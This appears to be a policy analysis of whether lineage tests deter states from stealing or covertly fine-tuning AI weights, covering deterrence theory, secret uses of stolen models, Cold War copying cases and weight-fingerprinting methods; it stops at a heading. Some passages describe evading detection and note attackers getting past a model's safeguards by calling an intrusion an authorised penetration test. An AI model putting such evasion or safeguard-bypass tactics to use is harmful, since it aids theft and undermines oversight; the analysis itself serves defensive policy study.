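# Whether lineage detection deters states from stealing or secretly fine-tuning AI model weights

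## Lineage detection, weight theft and what deterrence requires

Lineage detection means testing an AI model to see whether it was derived from another. A company that suspects a rival of reworking its model can compare the two models' weights, if it has access to both, or their answers to the same questions. A government might decide against stealing weights if it expected such tests to reveal the origin of any model built on them. Whether governments would reason that way depends on espionage, diplomacy and punishment at least as much as on machine learning.

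### Weights and the models made from them

A current AI model is a very large network of simple arithmetic operations, and its weights are the numbers those operations use. Training starts with roughly random weights and adjusts them, using an enormous amount of data, until the network's outputs become useful. The developer then has the weights as a set of files. Anyone who has those files and suitable chips and software can run the model and modify it.

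This is why so much of the worry about AI espionage concerns weights in particular. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on how the United States government might detect and respond to AI-related threats, singles them out because they combine the results of several expensive things at once: computing power, collected and processed data, improvements to the training algorithms. A thief who copies the weights can skip all of that and may get the use of the full model for a tiny fraction of what training it cost. The paper claims this only for some cases, and the hedge is a fair one. A copy doesn't bring the engineers with it, or the data centres that a state would need to serve the model to millions of users, or the next model. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a closed model in the hundreds of millions of dollars, so even a partial saving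 is large. (A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private and sells access through an app or an API, an interface that lets other people's software send it queries. Developers of open-weight models publish the files for anyone to download.)

Copying also differs from most theft in that the owner still has the files. An owner who later learns of the copy has no dependable way to get it back.

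A thief can modify a stolen model before running it. Fine-tuning trains the model further, usually on a much smaller and more specialised dataset, and can change its behaviour a good deal while changing the weights only slightly. Merging combines the weights of two or more compatible models, in the simplest case by averaging the corresponding weights. Compression rounds the weights or discards some of them so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Each method requires the parent model's weights and produces a derivative, a new model descended from the parent.

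Distillation produces a derivative without access to the original model's weights. As Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* explains, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one to reproduce its performance. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. A competitor with an account can do it to another company's model, against the terms of service, and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese firms of doing so in February 2026. Headlines tend to call this stealing too, but a suspect model that answers like Claude may have been trained on millions of purchased answers rather than built from stolen weights. A lineage test therefore provides evidence of weight theft only if it can rule out distillation.

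Lineage detection gives stronger evidence of the theft of a closed model's weights than of covert fine-tuning. If a foreign ministry is running a descendant of a model whose developer never released or shared the weights, the match is itself incriminating. In covert fine-tuning, the state already holds the weights, perhaps because the developer published them or an agreement gave it a copy, and secretly trains them further for a purpose that the licence or agreement forbids. A match then shows only that the state's model came from weights it was entitled to have, so the accuser would also have to show what further training took place and why it broke the terms.

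### Punishment, denial and detection

The standard vocabulary for discouraging states comes from the Cold War, specifically from the American political scientist Glenn Snyder, who distinguished deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment in a 1959 Princeton monograph. Snyder (1961), in *Deterrence and Defense*, then tried to fit deterrence and defence into one theoretical framework. In his account, defence reduces what an enemy is able to do, while deterrence acts on what the enemy intends. Because deterrence is psychological, forces can have a large deterrent effect without ever being used in combat.

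Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, a Japanese air force study, describes Snyder's distinction between deterrence by denial and by punishment in its original military form. Denial rests on the ability to stop an enemy from taking the territory it wants, and punishment on the threat of nuclear retaliation for trying. More generally, denial persuades a state that the act will probably fail or bring no benefit, while punishment persuades it that it will regret the act even if it succeeds. Snyder thought nobody could draw an absolutely sharp line between the two. For model weights, denial would mean security good enough that the theft fails, or some arrangement that leaves the thief with files it can't use to its advantage. Punishment would mean sanctions, prosecutions, expulsions or retaliation in kind.

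Yamashita also takes from Snyder the point that punishment threatens more damage than denial, but the deterring side is generally less likely to carry it out, since carrying out a very destructive threat invites an equally destructive reply. A milder version of this plausibly holds for espionage. Trade sanctions heavy enough to outweigh the value of a frontier model would hurt the country that imposed them, and the thief would know it.

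*Deterrence by Detection* (Mahnken, Sharp and Kim, 2020), a report for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington research institute, proposed the idea as a military concept. It called for keeping 92 long-endurance drones over places such as the Taiwan Strait and the Baltics, on the premise that China and Russia are less likely to attempt opportunistic aggression if they know that others are watching constantly and can publicise what they see. Under this concept, detection need only be likely enough to put doubt in the minds of an adversary's leaders.

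The drones in this scheme would do two things. They would warn American and allied forces early enough to move and defeat the attack, which contributes to denial. They would also produce evidence, which damages the aggressor's reputation and justifies countermeasures. Lineage detection can provide only evidence, because the weights are already gone by the time there is a derivative to test. A drone patrol is also visible and continuous, whereas a lineage test begins when someone has a suspect model to examine.

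Detection raises the chance that punishment or denial will follow. It blocks nothing itself, and it imposes no penalty except where exposure itself hurts. *Bad Idea*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) essay that criticises deterrence by detection, grants that deterrence is impossible without detection but objects that detection is only the starting point. Intelligence analysts still have to interpret what the sensors pick up, the defence department needs a credible response, and politicians have to be willing to act. These conditions are hard to meet even when the evidence is film of ships and troops, and they are unlikely to be easier to meet when it is a statistical comparison of two neural networks.

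### Six premises

The claim that lineage detection deters a state from stealing weights can be written out as an argument with six premises.

1. The derivative surfaces: it becomes open to testing by outsiders, through a public release, an API, a sale, an export or a leak.
2. The test matches the derivative to the stolen model, with few enough false alarms that people believe the result.
3. Investigators tie the match to a state, and not merely to a company, a criminal group or an unknown uploader.
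4. A costly response follows.
5. The cost exceeds what the state gained from the weights.
6. The state believes all of this before it acts.

Of the items on the list, lineage detection supplies only the match. Tying the act to a state requires evidence from outside the model. Specialists call this step attribution, which means assigning responsibility for an act to a particular person, organisation or government.

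Yamashita gives a formula, due to the political scientist Alexander George, that shows how the premises fit together. Deterrence is likely to succeed when the would-be aggressor accepts that

*p*(*C* + *R*) > (1 − *p*)*B*

where *p* is the probability of retaliation, *C* the cost to the aggressor, *R* the damage it expects to suffer, and *B* the benefit of the attack. The first four premises together determine *p*. The fifth is the inequality. The sixth is the reminder that every letter in it stands for the state's own estimate, whatever the truth may be.

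The formula needs one adjustment for weight theft. Its right-hand side includes the benefit only when no retaliation comes, which makes sense for an invasion that retaliation might reverse. But a state that has copied a model generally keeps it whether or not anyone punishes the theft. The benefit is therefore nearly certain, and the condition becomes *p*(*C* + *R*) > *B*, which is harder to meet.

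Now put some numbers in. These are invented, and somewhat generous. Suppose the stolen model has a 50% chance of surfacing. If it surfaces, the test has a 95% chance of producing a convincing match; given a match, investigators have a 70% chance of pinning it on the state; given that, there is a 50% chance of a response that really costs something. Then

*p* = 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.17

and the penalty has to be worth about six times the stolen model before the theft becomes a bad bet. (George's original version would ask for five times.) No single step in the chain looks hopeless. The product is still low, because each probability applies only to the cases that got through the step before.

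In this example, improving the test from 95% to 100% raises *p* only from about 0.166 to 0.175. The chance that the model surfaces matters much more. If the state keeps the model inside its own agencies and that chance falls from 50% to 10%, *p* falls to about 0.03 and the penalty has to be thirty times the gain. The uses a state can make of weights without the derivative ever surfacing may be called the internal-use gap, and the thief largely chooses its size.

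Deterrence could work better than this arithmetic suggests, for two reasons. First, exposure may hurt a state through embarrassment or lost customers even without an organised response, as Mahnken and his co-authors expected of their drones. That harm would begin as soon as attribution succeeds, which has a probability of about 0.33 in the example. Second, states may overestimate their chances of exposure. A government unsure how good the tests are might hold back even if they are mediocre, and this is the strongest form of the argument that detection need only raise doubt.

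That last point has a limit, because a government that is uncertain about a test, the skill of foreign investigators or the temper of a foreign president has much less reason to be uncertain about its own plans for the model. If it intends to use the weights only in secret, better tests give it little to worry about unless it fears a leak. The threat may then produce displacement, where the state still steals the weights but uses them in secret when it would otherwise have used them openly. Someone watching only public releases could easily mistake this for successful deterrence.

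The same six steps apply to covert fine-tuning, but the matching step is more demanding. An investigator has to do more than trace the model's parentage, because that parentage may be legal.

### The public record of weight theft

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of model weight theft as of December 2025. This does not show that weights are secure, since the same passage cites research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable and best-resourced attackers. It also notes that intruders have breached leading AI companies in other ways, including by infiltrating Microsoft's email systems.

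Nine months later, on 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their weights, and for an account of their security measures. He warned that a Chinese theft of advanced weights could wipe out the American lead in AI at a single click. The French version of the Reuters story that revealed the letters, Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, contrasted the many reported cases of distillation by Chinese firms with the few known cases of malicious actors stealing weights. "Few" implies that some thefts are known, but Alper may be using looser wording than the safety report or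 counting incidents that fall short of confirmed theft. Neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy in Washington responded immediately to Reuters.

Later events have made the record slightly less certain without clearly changing it. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, described two intrusions at Fireworks, an American company that supplies AI systems and tools to more than 10,000 customers. In the second, on 24 October, the attackers reached development machines and obtained datasets and "other AI-related data", which may or may not include weights. Fireworks attributed the earlier intrusion to a well-known criminal group with financial motives, so it was probably not state theft.

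On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released a joint report on Chinese AI models. Its third finding is that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities "extracted" from American models. None of its five headline findings is about stolen weights, but this is at most weak evidence that congressional investigators knew of no such theft. The report also has a classified annex, and a government that had learned of a weight theft through its own spying would have good reason to put it there.

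The thin record is only weak evidence that something is deterring states, because undetected theft would also leave a thin record. Suppose that three thefts had taken place and that each had a 10% chance of becoming public. The chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. If no state had stolen anything, the chance of an empty record would be close to 100%. An empty record is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely with no thefts as with three, and the difference is smaller still if a careful state can reduce its chance of exposure below 10%.

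Even certainty that no theft had occurred would not show that lineage detection had deterred states. They might have tried and been stopped by security, or decided that distillation and free open-weight models met enough of their needs. If fear did hold them back, they may have feared intrusion detection or retaliation for hacking in general, not lineage tests.

A record of attempts on the weights, which is part of what Khanna asked for, would help tell these possibilities apart. A state that fears punishment should make few attempts, while one stopped by good security should leave evidence of failed ones. Many serious attempts in the companies' files would count against the idea that states are already deterred. A short list would be harder to interpret, since states might be holding back or the best intruders might have gone undetected.

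## Uses of stolen weights that expose them to testing, and uses that do not

A lineage test requires access to the suspect model or at least some of its outputs, and a thief has no reason to provide either. Whether outsiders can test a model derived from stolen weights therefore depends mostly on what the state wants it for.

### How a derivative comes into view

Publishing a derivative's weights exposes them to the most testing, because anyone can download them. But only someone who also holds the stolen model's weights can compare the two directly. For a closed model, that is usually the developer, who has to suspect something and look. Detection is harder if nobody outside the developer had seen the stolen model. According to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays a Bloomberg report, intruders at Fireworks reached partially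 created AI models in some cases. If one of those turned up in a foreign release, probably only the people who had been building it would recognise it.

A state might publish stolen weights to damage their owner. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, raises the possibility that a thief could remove a model's safeguards and redistribute it at scale. If the thief uploaded the weights anonymously, testers could match them to the original model but would have very little evidence of who had uploaded them.

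A public API lets outsiders send questions and compare the answers with those of the suspected parent model, but the operator can block questions or add hidden instructions. Even a perfect match does not prove that the operator has a copy, because the operator may be passing the questions on to the original model. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes a grey market of such proxies, called "transfer stations", which Chinese firms use to reach American models despite regional restrictions. A commercial product generally reveals less than an API, since other software sits between the customer and the model. But a product that runs on the customer's own machines has to contain the weights in some form.

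When a state sells or gives a model to another state, the recipient may get the weights or a locked machine that runs them. Third parties get nothing until the recipient leaks, changes sides or cooperates. A defector from the thief's own programme could in principle bring out the weights, but a large model's files run to hundreds of gigabytes, and it is much safer to leave with a few documents or only what one remembers. Capture could yield a complete copy. This seems unlikely for a model in a data centre on the thief's own soil, but more plausible for a smaller version installed on a drone or ship.

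The text and code an operation leaves behind are the poorest evidence. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes an AI-driven intrusion against the Taiwanese government in July 2026 by attackers with suspected links to China. Over four days, up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. CyberScoop reported that the Israeli security firm Dream found the operation through an online archive of nearly 1,400 files. Even with this unusually rich set of traces, Dream couldn't determine which model the attackers had used. More of the model's raw output might have settled the question, but a careful state would leave less behind than these attackers did.

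Investigators do much better when the attacker rents a model. Trend Micro traced one group's prompts to a commercial language-model service. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* could describe an operation phase by phase because the attackers had built it on Claude Code, a tool that runs on Anthropic's own models. The signs of distillation that American agencies advise companies to look for also appear in records the provider keeps: accounts that run continuously, new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately, and groups of accounts with synchronized activity.

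A thief with its own copy creates none of these records. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* makes the same point about models that anyone may download, which are harder to monitor because they can run on the user's own hardware. The same would be true of a stolen closed model, so a state that steals the weights avoids the monitoring that has caught many of those who misuse hosted models.

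### What a state would want the weights for

Cyber operations are an obvious use for stolen weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI companies' security analyses already indicate that state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations. The attackers in Taiwan had to get round their model's safeguards by labelling the work an authorised penetration test. An agency that held the weights could train the safeguards away, and no provider could close its account. Outsiders would see only what the operation left on its victims' systems.

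Intelligence analysis gives outsiders even less to test. An agency might use the model to translate intercepted calls, search millions of documents or draft assessments. Both the source material and the resulting reports are secret, and the readers have security clearances. Weapons design and military planning are similar, except where the armed forces load the model onto equipment that an enemy could capture.

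A state might also use the stolen model for AI research. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists AI research and development by the holder of an unauthorised copy among the dangers of a model leaving its developer's control. The stolen model would write code, run experiments and suggest better training methods, and the state would use the results in models it trained from scratch. Those models might be on public sale within a year, but they would contain none of the stolen weights and need not have learned from the stolen model's answers, so there may be no lineage to detect.

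Using stolen weights to generate training data is a less clear case. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint US security advisory, says that distillation gives the Chinese firms that practise it significantly shorter development times and lower costs. The firms collected their data by sending millions of requests through pools of accounts and proxies, and developers can throttle such requests or degrade the answers. A state with its own copy of the weights can generate as many answers as its computers allow and record the probability the model gives to every possible next word, which is more informative to train on than the finished text. A model trained this way is a derivative by distillation, and testers could gain access to it if the state released it.

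Commercial products are the one use on the list that requires exposure, because customers have to reach the model.

The table lists these uses, plus export and open release, with what outsiders would normally obtain from each. The ratings are rough judgements, since nobody has measured them.

| Use | People close to the model | What outsiders normally obtain | Exposure to a lineage test |
|---|---|---|---|
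| Intelligence analysis | Cleared staff | Nothing | Very low |
| Weapons and military planning | Cleared staff, some contractors | Nothing, unless an enemy captures equipment with the model on it | Very low, higher in the field |
| Automating AI research | Researchers in an agency or national laboratory | Later models that inherit ideas but no weights | Very low |
| Cyber operations | Operators, some contractors | Stray code and text on victims' systems | Low |
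| Generating training data | Developers of the state's own models | Models trained on the data, if anyone releases them | Moderate, but the match points to distillation |
| Export to another state | Foreign officials and engineers | Nothing at first; perhaps weights if the buyer cooperates | Low, rising over the years |
| Commercial product or API | Company staff, then the public | Query access | High |
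| Open release | Anyone | The full weights | Near certain |

Intelligence analysis, military planning, AI research and most cyber operations fall within the internal-use gap, where lineage testing is normally impossible because outsiders can neither obtain the derivative's weights nor query it. Generating training data falls partly within the gap, because the stolen model stays hidden but models trained on its output may not. The size of the gap in practice depends on how much these secret uses are worth compared with public ones, which varies a good deal between states.

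The invented figures from the six-step example can illustrate how displacement could work. In that example, a model that has surfaced leads to a penalty about a third of the time (0.95 × 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.33). Suppose that secret use alone has a 10% chance of surfacing, and that adding a commercial product raises it to 90%. If the penalty is 10 units, the expected penalty is 0.33 units for secret use, and the product adds about 2.7. A state would then give up a product worth 2 units but still steal the weights for secret uses worth 1 unit.

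### Three thought experiments

An intelligence agency could run a stolen model on a network with no outside connection. A few hundred analysts might use it under a domestic name, with perhaps a dozen people knowing where it came from. Outsiders would not normally see the model or its outputs. A foreign service could still recruit an analyst to type in a prepared list of questions and photograph the answers. This form of query access would be slow and very dangerous for the analyst, and the list would have to be short. The service would also need some reason to suspect this agency and this model before it took the risk.

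If the state passes the weights to a national company that fine-tunes them and sells access under its own brand, outsiders can query the derivative on the day it launches. If the company also publishes the weights, as many Chinese developers do, copies will soon be on American machines. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models are already in wide use across the American economy, and although much of this use is hard to track, a tester needs only one copy. The company also has engineers who change jobs, and it may have foreign customers it doesn't want to lose. Links between such companies and the military already attract attention. The committee devoted an annex to the Chinese developer Zhipu and the cyberspace force of the People's Liberation Army.

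A lineage test threatens this plan, and the company might well refuse the weights. But the state can easily avoid the problem by keeping the weights and giving the company a large set of the model's answers to train on. The company's model would then look like the product of distillation. Several Chinese firms have already been accused of distillation, and another accusation would harm them less than proof of weight theft.

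In the last case, a state steals the weights, uses them for six months to write training data for its own models, check those and other models' work, and help researchers with their code, and then deletes them. After the deletion, nobody can capture or query the stolen model. The state keeps a better training method, which can't be traced to the stolen model, and perhaps some models that resemble it, but training on purchased answers would explain the resemblance equally well. Staff would still remember what happened, and stray backups or access logs might survive, so a witness could expose the theft years later. A tester would have very little evidence to confirm the witness's story. By deleting the weights, the state gives up a working model that may still be better than its own, though this matters less as its own models catch up.

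### The argument from the gap, and the replies

The case against deterrence is that the prospect of a test gives a state no reason to hold back if uses that do not expose the weights to testing are enough to make the theft worthwhile. Replies to this argument mostly dispute the assumption that a state can keep its use of the model secret, rather than whether those uses are valuable enough.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), drawing on work by the political scientist Vipin Narang, describes three strategies states use to pursue nuclear weapons. A state can hedge by building up civilian technology without deciding on a bomb, hide by developing the bomb in secret until it can reveal a finished arsenal, or sprint by building it openly and fast. States tend to hedge where others are good at detection and to hide where they think they can evade it. A hiding state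 that fears exposure may switch to sprinting. If the same pattern holds for stolen weights, a test that works only on public models will encourage hiding, and a thief that expects exposure soon may hurry to get what it can from the model first.

One reply is that insiders may reveal a secret project. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which drafts a treaty to restrict the most advanced AI, relies on whistleblowers both to reveal secret violations and to deter them, because people inside a secret project may fear what it could create. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes secure and anonymous channels for whistleblowers, and sting operations to catch researchers willing to join a covert project.

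Much of this also applies to weight theft, but the motive to report is weaker. An engineer who believes that a superintelligent machine could kill everyone has a strong reason to report work on one, while an analyst who uses a stolen foreign model to translate documents may consider it ordinary espionage, or even be proud of it. The treaty paper discusses paying whistleblowers and acknowledges that other countries might see this as bribing their citizens to defect. A country would certainly see it that way if the payment were for exposing a theft by its own intelligence service.

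The more people know that a model was stolen, the more likely the secret is to leak. Suppose each of them has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance per year of telling a journalist or a foreign government. If 20 people know, the chance that at least one talks within five years is about 10%. If 1,000 people know, it is over 99%. But ten thousand officials can use a system without knowing that its weights came from California, provided the few who prepared it have renamed it and trained it to describe itself differently. This weakens another reply, that a state can't use a stolen model widely because a secret with so many users won't last. Serving a whole government with a frontier model does take many computers and people, but the users don't need to know where the model came from.

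Contractors bring more people into an operation, and they have also been careless. Lee describes a contractor group whose parent company worked for China's Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army. The group ran a scanning platform and a network of relays from 2018 until June 2026. The United States Justice Department seized the domains behind them in August 2026. The contractors did expose the operation, but only after eight years, by which time a stolen model would have been out of date several times over.

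The more serious reply is that intelligence services penetrate secret programmes. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes how they might identify the people and organisations most likely to run a covert project, then use informants and intercepted communications, as they have with secret weapons programmes. The wartime atomic bomb project gives this reply some support. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord infers from that project that key ideas about advanced AI would leak even under security as tight as that at Los Alamos. Los Alamos leaked, so a secret programme built on a stolen model could leak too.

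How often this would work is uncertain. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists among its open research questions how large the risk of secret AI projects is and what governments can do to detect them. The Soviet Union kept quiet about what its spies at Los Alamos told it. A government that learns of a weight theft from an informant may also keep quiet, since an accusation could get the informant killed.

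A government that detects stolen weights may also have political reasons to stay silent. In July 1982 the Reagan administration secretly sent General Vernon Walters to meet Pakistan's military ruler, Zia-ul-Haq. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* recounts that Walters told Zia Washington had "incontrovertible intelligence" about Pakistan's covert nuclear purchases. But publicity could have jeopardised American aid to Pakistan, which Washington needed for its secret war against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

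A private warning can still deter, so a state may have reason to fear foreign spies even if it never expects a public accusation. In that case, the main deterrent would be the spies, and the test would only support their findings. An informant who can say where the model came from has already provided the information the test is meant to produce. The test adds most when the informant brings out something to examine, such as a fragment of the weights or a set of the model's answers, because the accusing government then has evidence that doesn't depend on one person's word.

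### A copied bomber and a stolen centrifuge

Two Cold War cases give some idea of how well a state can hide its copying. In one, the copy was a large machine that flew in public, while in the other, the copying state kept its machines inside a guarded plant.

In 1944 several American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Union after raids on Japanese targets, and the Soviet government kept them. This was legal, according to Ingenium's *An American in Moscow*, so the case resembles the misuse of a model that a state already holds more than it resembles theft. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29 within two years. Tupolev's engineers took one aircraft apart and measured, weighed and photographed every piece. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) describes a programme that involved scores of design bureaus, dozens of research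 institutes and hundreds of factories.

With that many participants, the secret started to leak. In 1946 the Soviet government tried to buy B-29 wheels, tyres and brakes abroad, and that November a German newspaper broke the story. According to Ingenium, most aviation experts rejected the report because they thought Soviet industry wasn't advanced enough.

On 3 August 1947, three bombers that looked exactly like B-29s flew over an air show near Moscow. Western observers at first took them for the B-29s that had landed in 1944. A fourth aircraft followed, a passenger version that no American factory had ever built, and it convinced the experts that the Soviet Union was producing its own. The bombers' resemblance to B-29s hadn't been enough evidence, because the originals would have looked the same. Similarly, a foreign AI service that answers just as an American model does may be running a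 copy or may be a proxy for the original.

The Soviet bomber, the Tu-4, supports the claim that wide use exposes a copy. But the Soviet government chose to show the aircraft, 26 months after Stalin ordered it, and a bomber fleet needs airfields and crews and can't stay indoors for long. Exposure did not obviously slow the programme, and more than 270 Tu-4s were in service by 1950. In the table's terms, the bomber was closer to a commercial product than to a model on an isolated network.

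The centrifuge case is closer to secret use. URENCO, a consortium set up by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany, enriched uranium in gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that can also make material for bombs. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for one of its Dutch contractors from 1972. Laufer (2005), in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*, records that in late 1974 Khan had 16 days of unsupervised access to advanced German designs that he was supposed to translate. On 15 December 1975 he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. Pakistan first enriched uranium on 4 April 1978.

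Dutch intelligence began monitoring Khan soon after he started work. *Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British archive file on the affair, adds that he asked staff to photograph centrifuge drawings for him and that his employers removed him from the project in 1975 over security concerns. He could still visit the Netherlands after that, because nobody grasped how serious his actions had been until 1979.

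A 1974 American intelligence estimate also called it "highly unlikely" that a country could undertake a secret centrifuge programme without the United States getting some indication of it. The National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010) points out that the estimate did not mention that the indications might come too late. Analysts expected Pakistan to use plutonium, and by some accounts they doubted that it could enrich uranium at all, the same mistake that aviation experts made about Tupolev.

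Pakistan's purchases exposed its enrichment plant. In 1978 British customs officials noticed a pattern of suspicious purchases, including inverters, the electrical devices that control a centrifuge's speed. A British assessment from that year, listed in an online archive as *Page 43 from FCO 372113* (2023), concluded that Pakistan was covertly assembling the plant. Khan had left more than two years earlier. According to Burr's *Maintain Impediments* (2019), it is still unclear how and when Washington learned of the espionage itself.

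Outsiders discovered Pakistan's enrichment programme through its purchases, before they could examine any of its centrifuges. Even so, the American arms control agency claims in the Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981* that tighter export controls delayed Pakistani enrichment by two years. Washington sought those controls in about 300 diplomatic appeals over three years. The agency was judging its own government's work, so it may have overstated the delay.

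A stolen AI model gives customs officials much less to notice than a centrifuge programme does. It needs chips and electricity, but any state with an AI programme is already buying those. Centrifuge parts could even point to a particular design. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how*, Italian intelligence reported in 1991 that a university in Tehran had ordered a magnet suitable for the upper bearing of a URENCO-type centrifuge. The hardware in a data centre doesn't identify stolen weights in this way, because the same chips run every model.

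Physical evidence of the design's origin came through exports, almost 28 years after Khan left the Netherlands. Khan began building an export network in the mid-1980s, and Laufer writes that Western intelligence services apparently missed the change completely because they believed he was working only for Pakistan. His network supplied Iran from the late 1980s and Libya from 1997. In October 2003 the authorities intercepted a German ship, the *BBC China*, carrying parts for 1,000 centrifuges bound for Libya. Two months later Libya gave up its nuclear programme and began to disclose what it had bought. The Nuclear Museum notes that Americans then found centrifuges of Dutch design in the country.

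From 1987, Khan's laboratory also drew attention to itself by publishing technical papers on its more advanced centrifuge features, with details that the United States and Europe would normally have classified. A state that has already got what it wanted from a stolen design may stop caring who recognises it. But a stolen AI model would probably be obsolete by the time the thief reached that stage.

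On this evidence, the replies are right that a large secret programme is likely to leak, and a state planning one should expect foreign governments to learn something within a few years. The evidence offers less support for lineage detection, because Pakistan had working centrifuges before Britain raised the alarm, and outsiders had machines to examine only because Khan sold them. A state that uses stolen weights for six months and exports nothing would give investigators far less time and probably no model to test.

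Even this may overstate how often secrets come out, because histories cover the programmes that outsiders eventually discovered. Khan's dealings with China show how long a transfer can escape public notice when both governments keep it secret. Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009) reports that he attended Mao's funeral in September 1976 and briefed Chinese nuclear officials on the stolen enrichment technology, and that Pakistan later helped China build a plant. Washington suspected by the 1980s that China was helping Pakistan, but the detailed public account of Pakistan's help to China came in 2009, 33 years after the funeral.

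## What a lineage test can show about a suspect model

Once a derivative has surfaced, investigators still have to match it to the stolen model. A lineage test can miss a real derivative or link two unrelated models. A false match is worse for the accuser, because a government that blames another based on a mistaken test will have trouble convincing anyone of its next accusation.

If the stolen model is closed, a government can't run most of these tests without the developer's help.

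### Reading the weights

A good weight-reading test compares models using quantities that don't change when the units inside a neural network are shuffled. These units have no natural order, so anyone can shuffle them consistently through the whole network without changing the model's answers. The new weights will then look unrelated to the old ones in a number-by-number comparison.

*SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) takes these quantities from a language model's attention layers, which compute how much each word in a text should draw on the others. Each layer contains a query matrix *Q* and a key matrix *K*, two large tables of weights that work as a pair. The test has five steps.

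1. Take *Q* and *K* from each of the first eight layers, which further training tends to change least.
2. Multiply them in two ways, to get *QK*ᵀ and *Q*ᵀ*K* (the ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places).
3. Compute the 256 largest singular values of *QK*ᵀ, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches space in its main directions. Compute the 256 largest eigenvalues of *Q*ᵀ*K*, the scaling factors along directions that the matrix stretches without turning.
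4. Rescale each list to the same overall length, so that only its shape matters. The fingerprint is then 16 lists of 256 numbers, for a model with billions of weights.
5. Subtract one model's fingerprint from the other's and add up the absolute differences. The total is the distance between the models.

To see why rearrangement doesn't help a copier, suppose that someone shuffles the units (a matrix *P*) and also transforms *Q* by an invertible matrix *C*, compensating in *K* so that the model's answers stay the same. The first product becomes

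*PQC* · *C*⁻¹*K*ᵀ*P*ᵀ = *P*(*QK*ᵀ)*P*ᵀ

*C* cancels out, and reordering a matrix's rows and columns doesn't change its singular values. A similar cancellation leaves the eigenvalues of *Q*ᵀ*K* unchanged. When Zhang and colleagues rearranged a model with 1.3 billion weights in these ways, its fingerprint changed by less than 0.03.

Fine-tuning usually moves the fingerprint only slightly. By a theorem called Weyl's inequality, no singular value can shift by more than the size of the change to the matrix, and most fine-tuning makes small changes. The chat version of Meta's Llama 2 7B, a model with 7 billion weights, is at a distance of 0.8 from the original. CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), is at a distance of 12.7.

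Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at 24, in the gap between related and unrelated models. In their main comparison, the most distant derivative, a coding version of Qwen2.5 from the Chinese company Alibaba, was at 21.0, and the nearest unrelated model was at 34.5. One drastically cut-down descendant of Llama 2 fell just inside the threshold, at 23.3. On LeafBench, a collection of 65 models from seven families, the test was right 99.6% of the time. They chose 24 partly because accuracy on LeafBench peaked there, which inflates that figure, but only slightly, since any threshold from 22 to 26 gave more than 99%.

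The coding version of Qwen2.5 is a better reason for caution, because ordinary specialised training moved it most of the way to the threshold even though nobody was trying to disguise it.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Transformer*, use similar singular values in a test called GhostSpec. It adds a way to pair up layers when two models have different numbers of them, and it gives a similarity score from 0 to 1. On 55 pairs of models, the better of its two versions had an F1 score of 0.987 (F1 counts both misses and false alarms), which is about what a single mistake would produce. But the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best result on those same 55 pairs.

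A GhostSpec match can also be hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues applied the test to Pangu Pro MoE, a model from the Chinese company Huawei whose origins were in dispute. The closest match, with a score of 0.95, was OpenMath-Nemotron-14B from the American chipmaker NVIDIA. But NVIDIA had made that model by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B, which itself scored 0.93. An investigator who had compared Pangu only with the NVIDIA model might have accused Huawei of copying an American company. Two models that share an ancestor can look as closely related as a parent and its copy, and the score doesn't show which came first. Wang and colleagues concluded only that Pangu had a potential connection to the Qwen2.5-14B family, which would take further evidence to confirm.

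In the same set of comparisons, Llama-2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B score 0.78, slightly more than Pangu scores against the coding version of Qwen2.5. Zhang and colleagues treat the smaller versions of the first two models as unrelated. Wang and colleagues don't explain the score, which an accused government would certainly cite in its defense.

### Questioning the model

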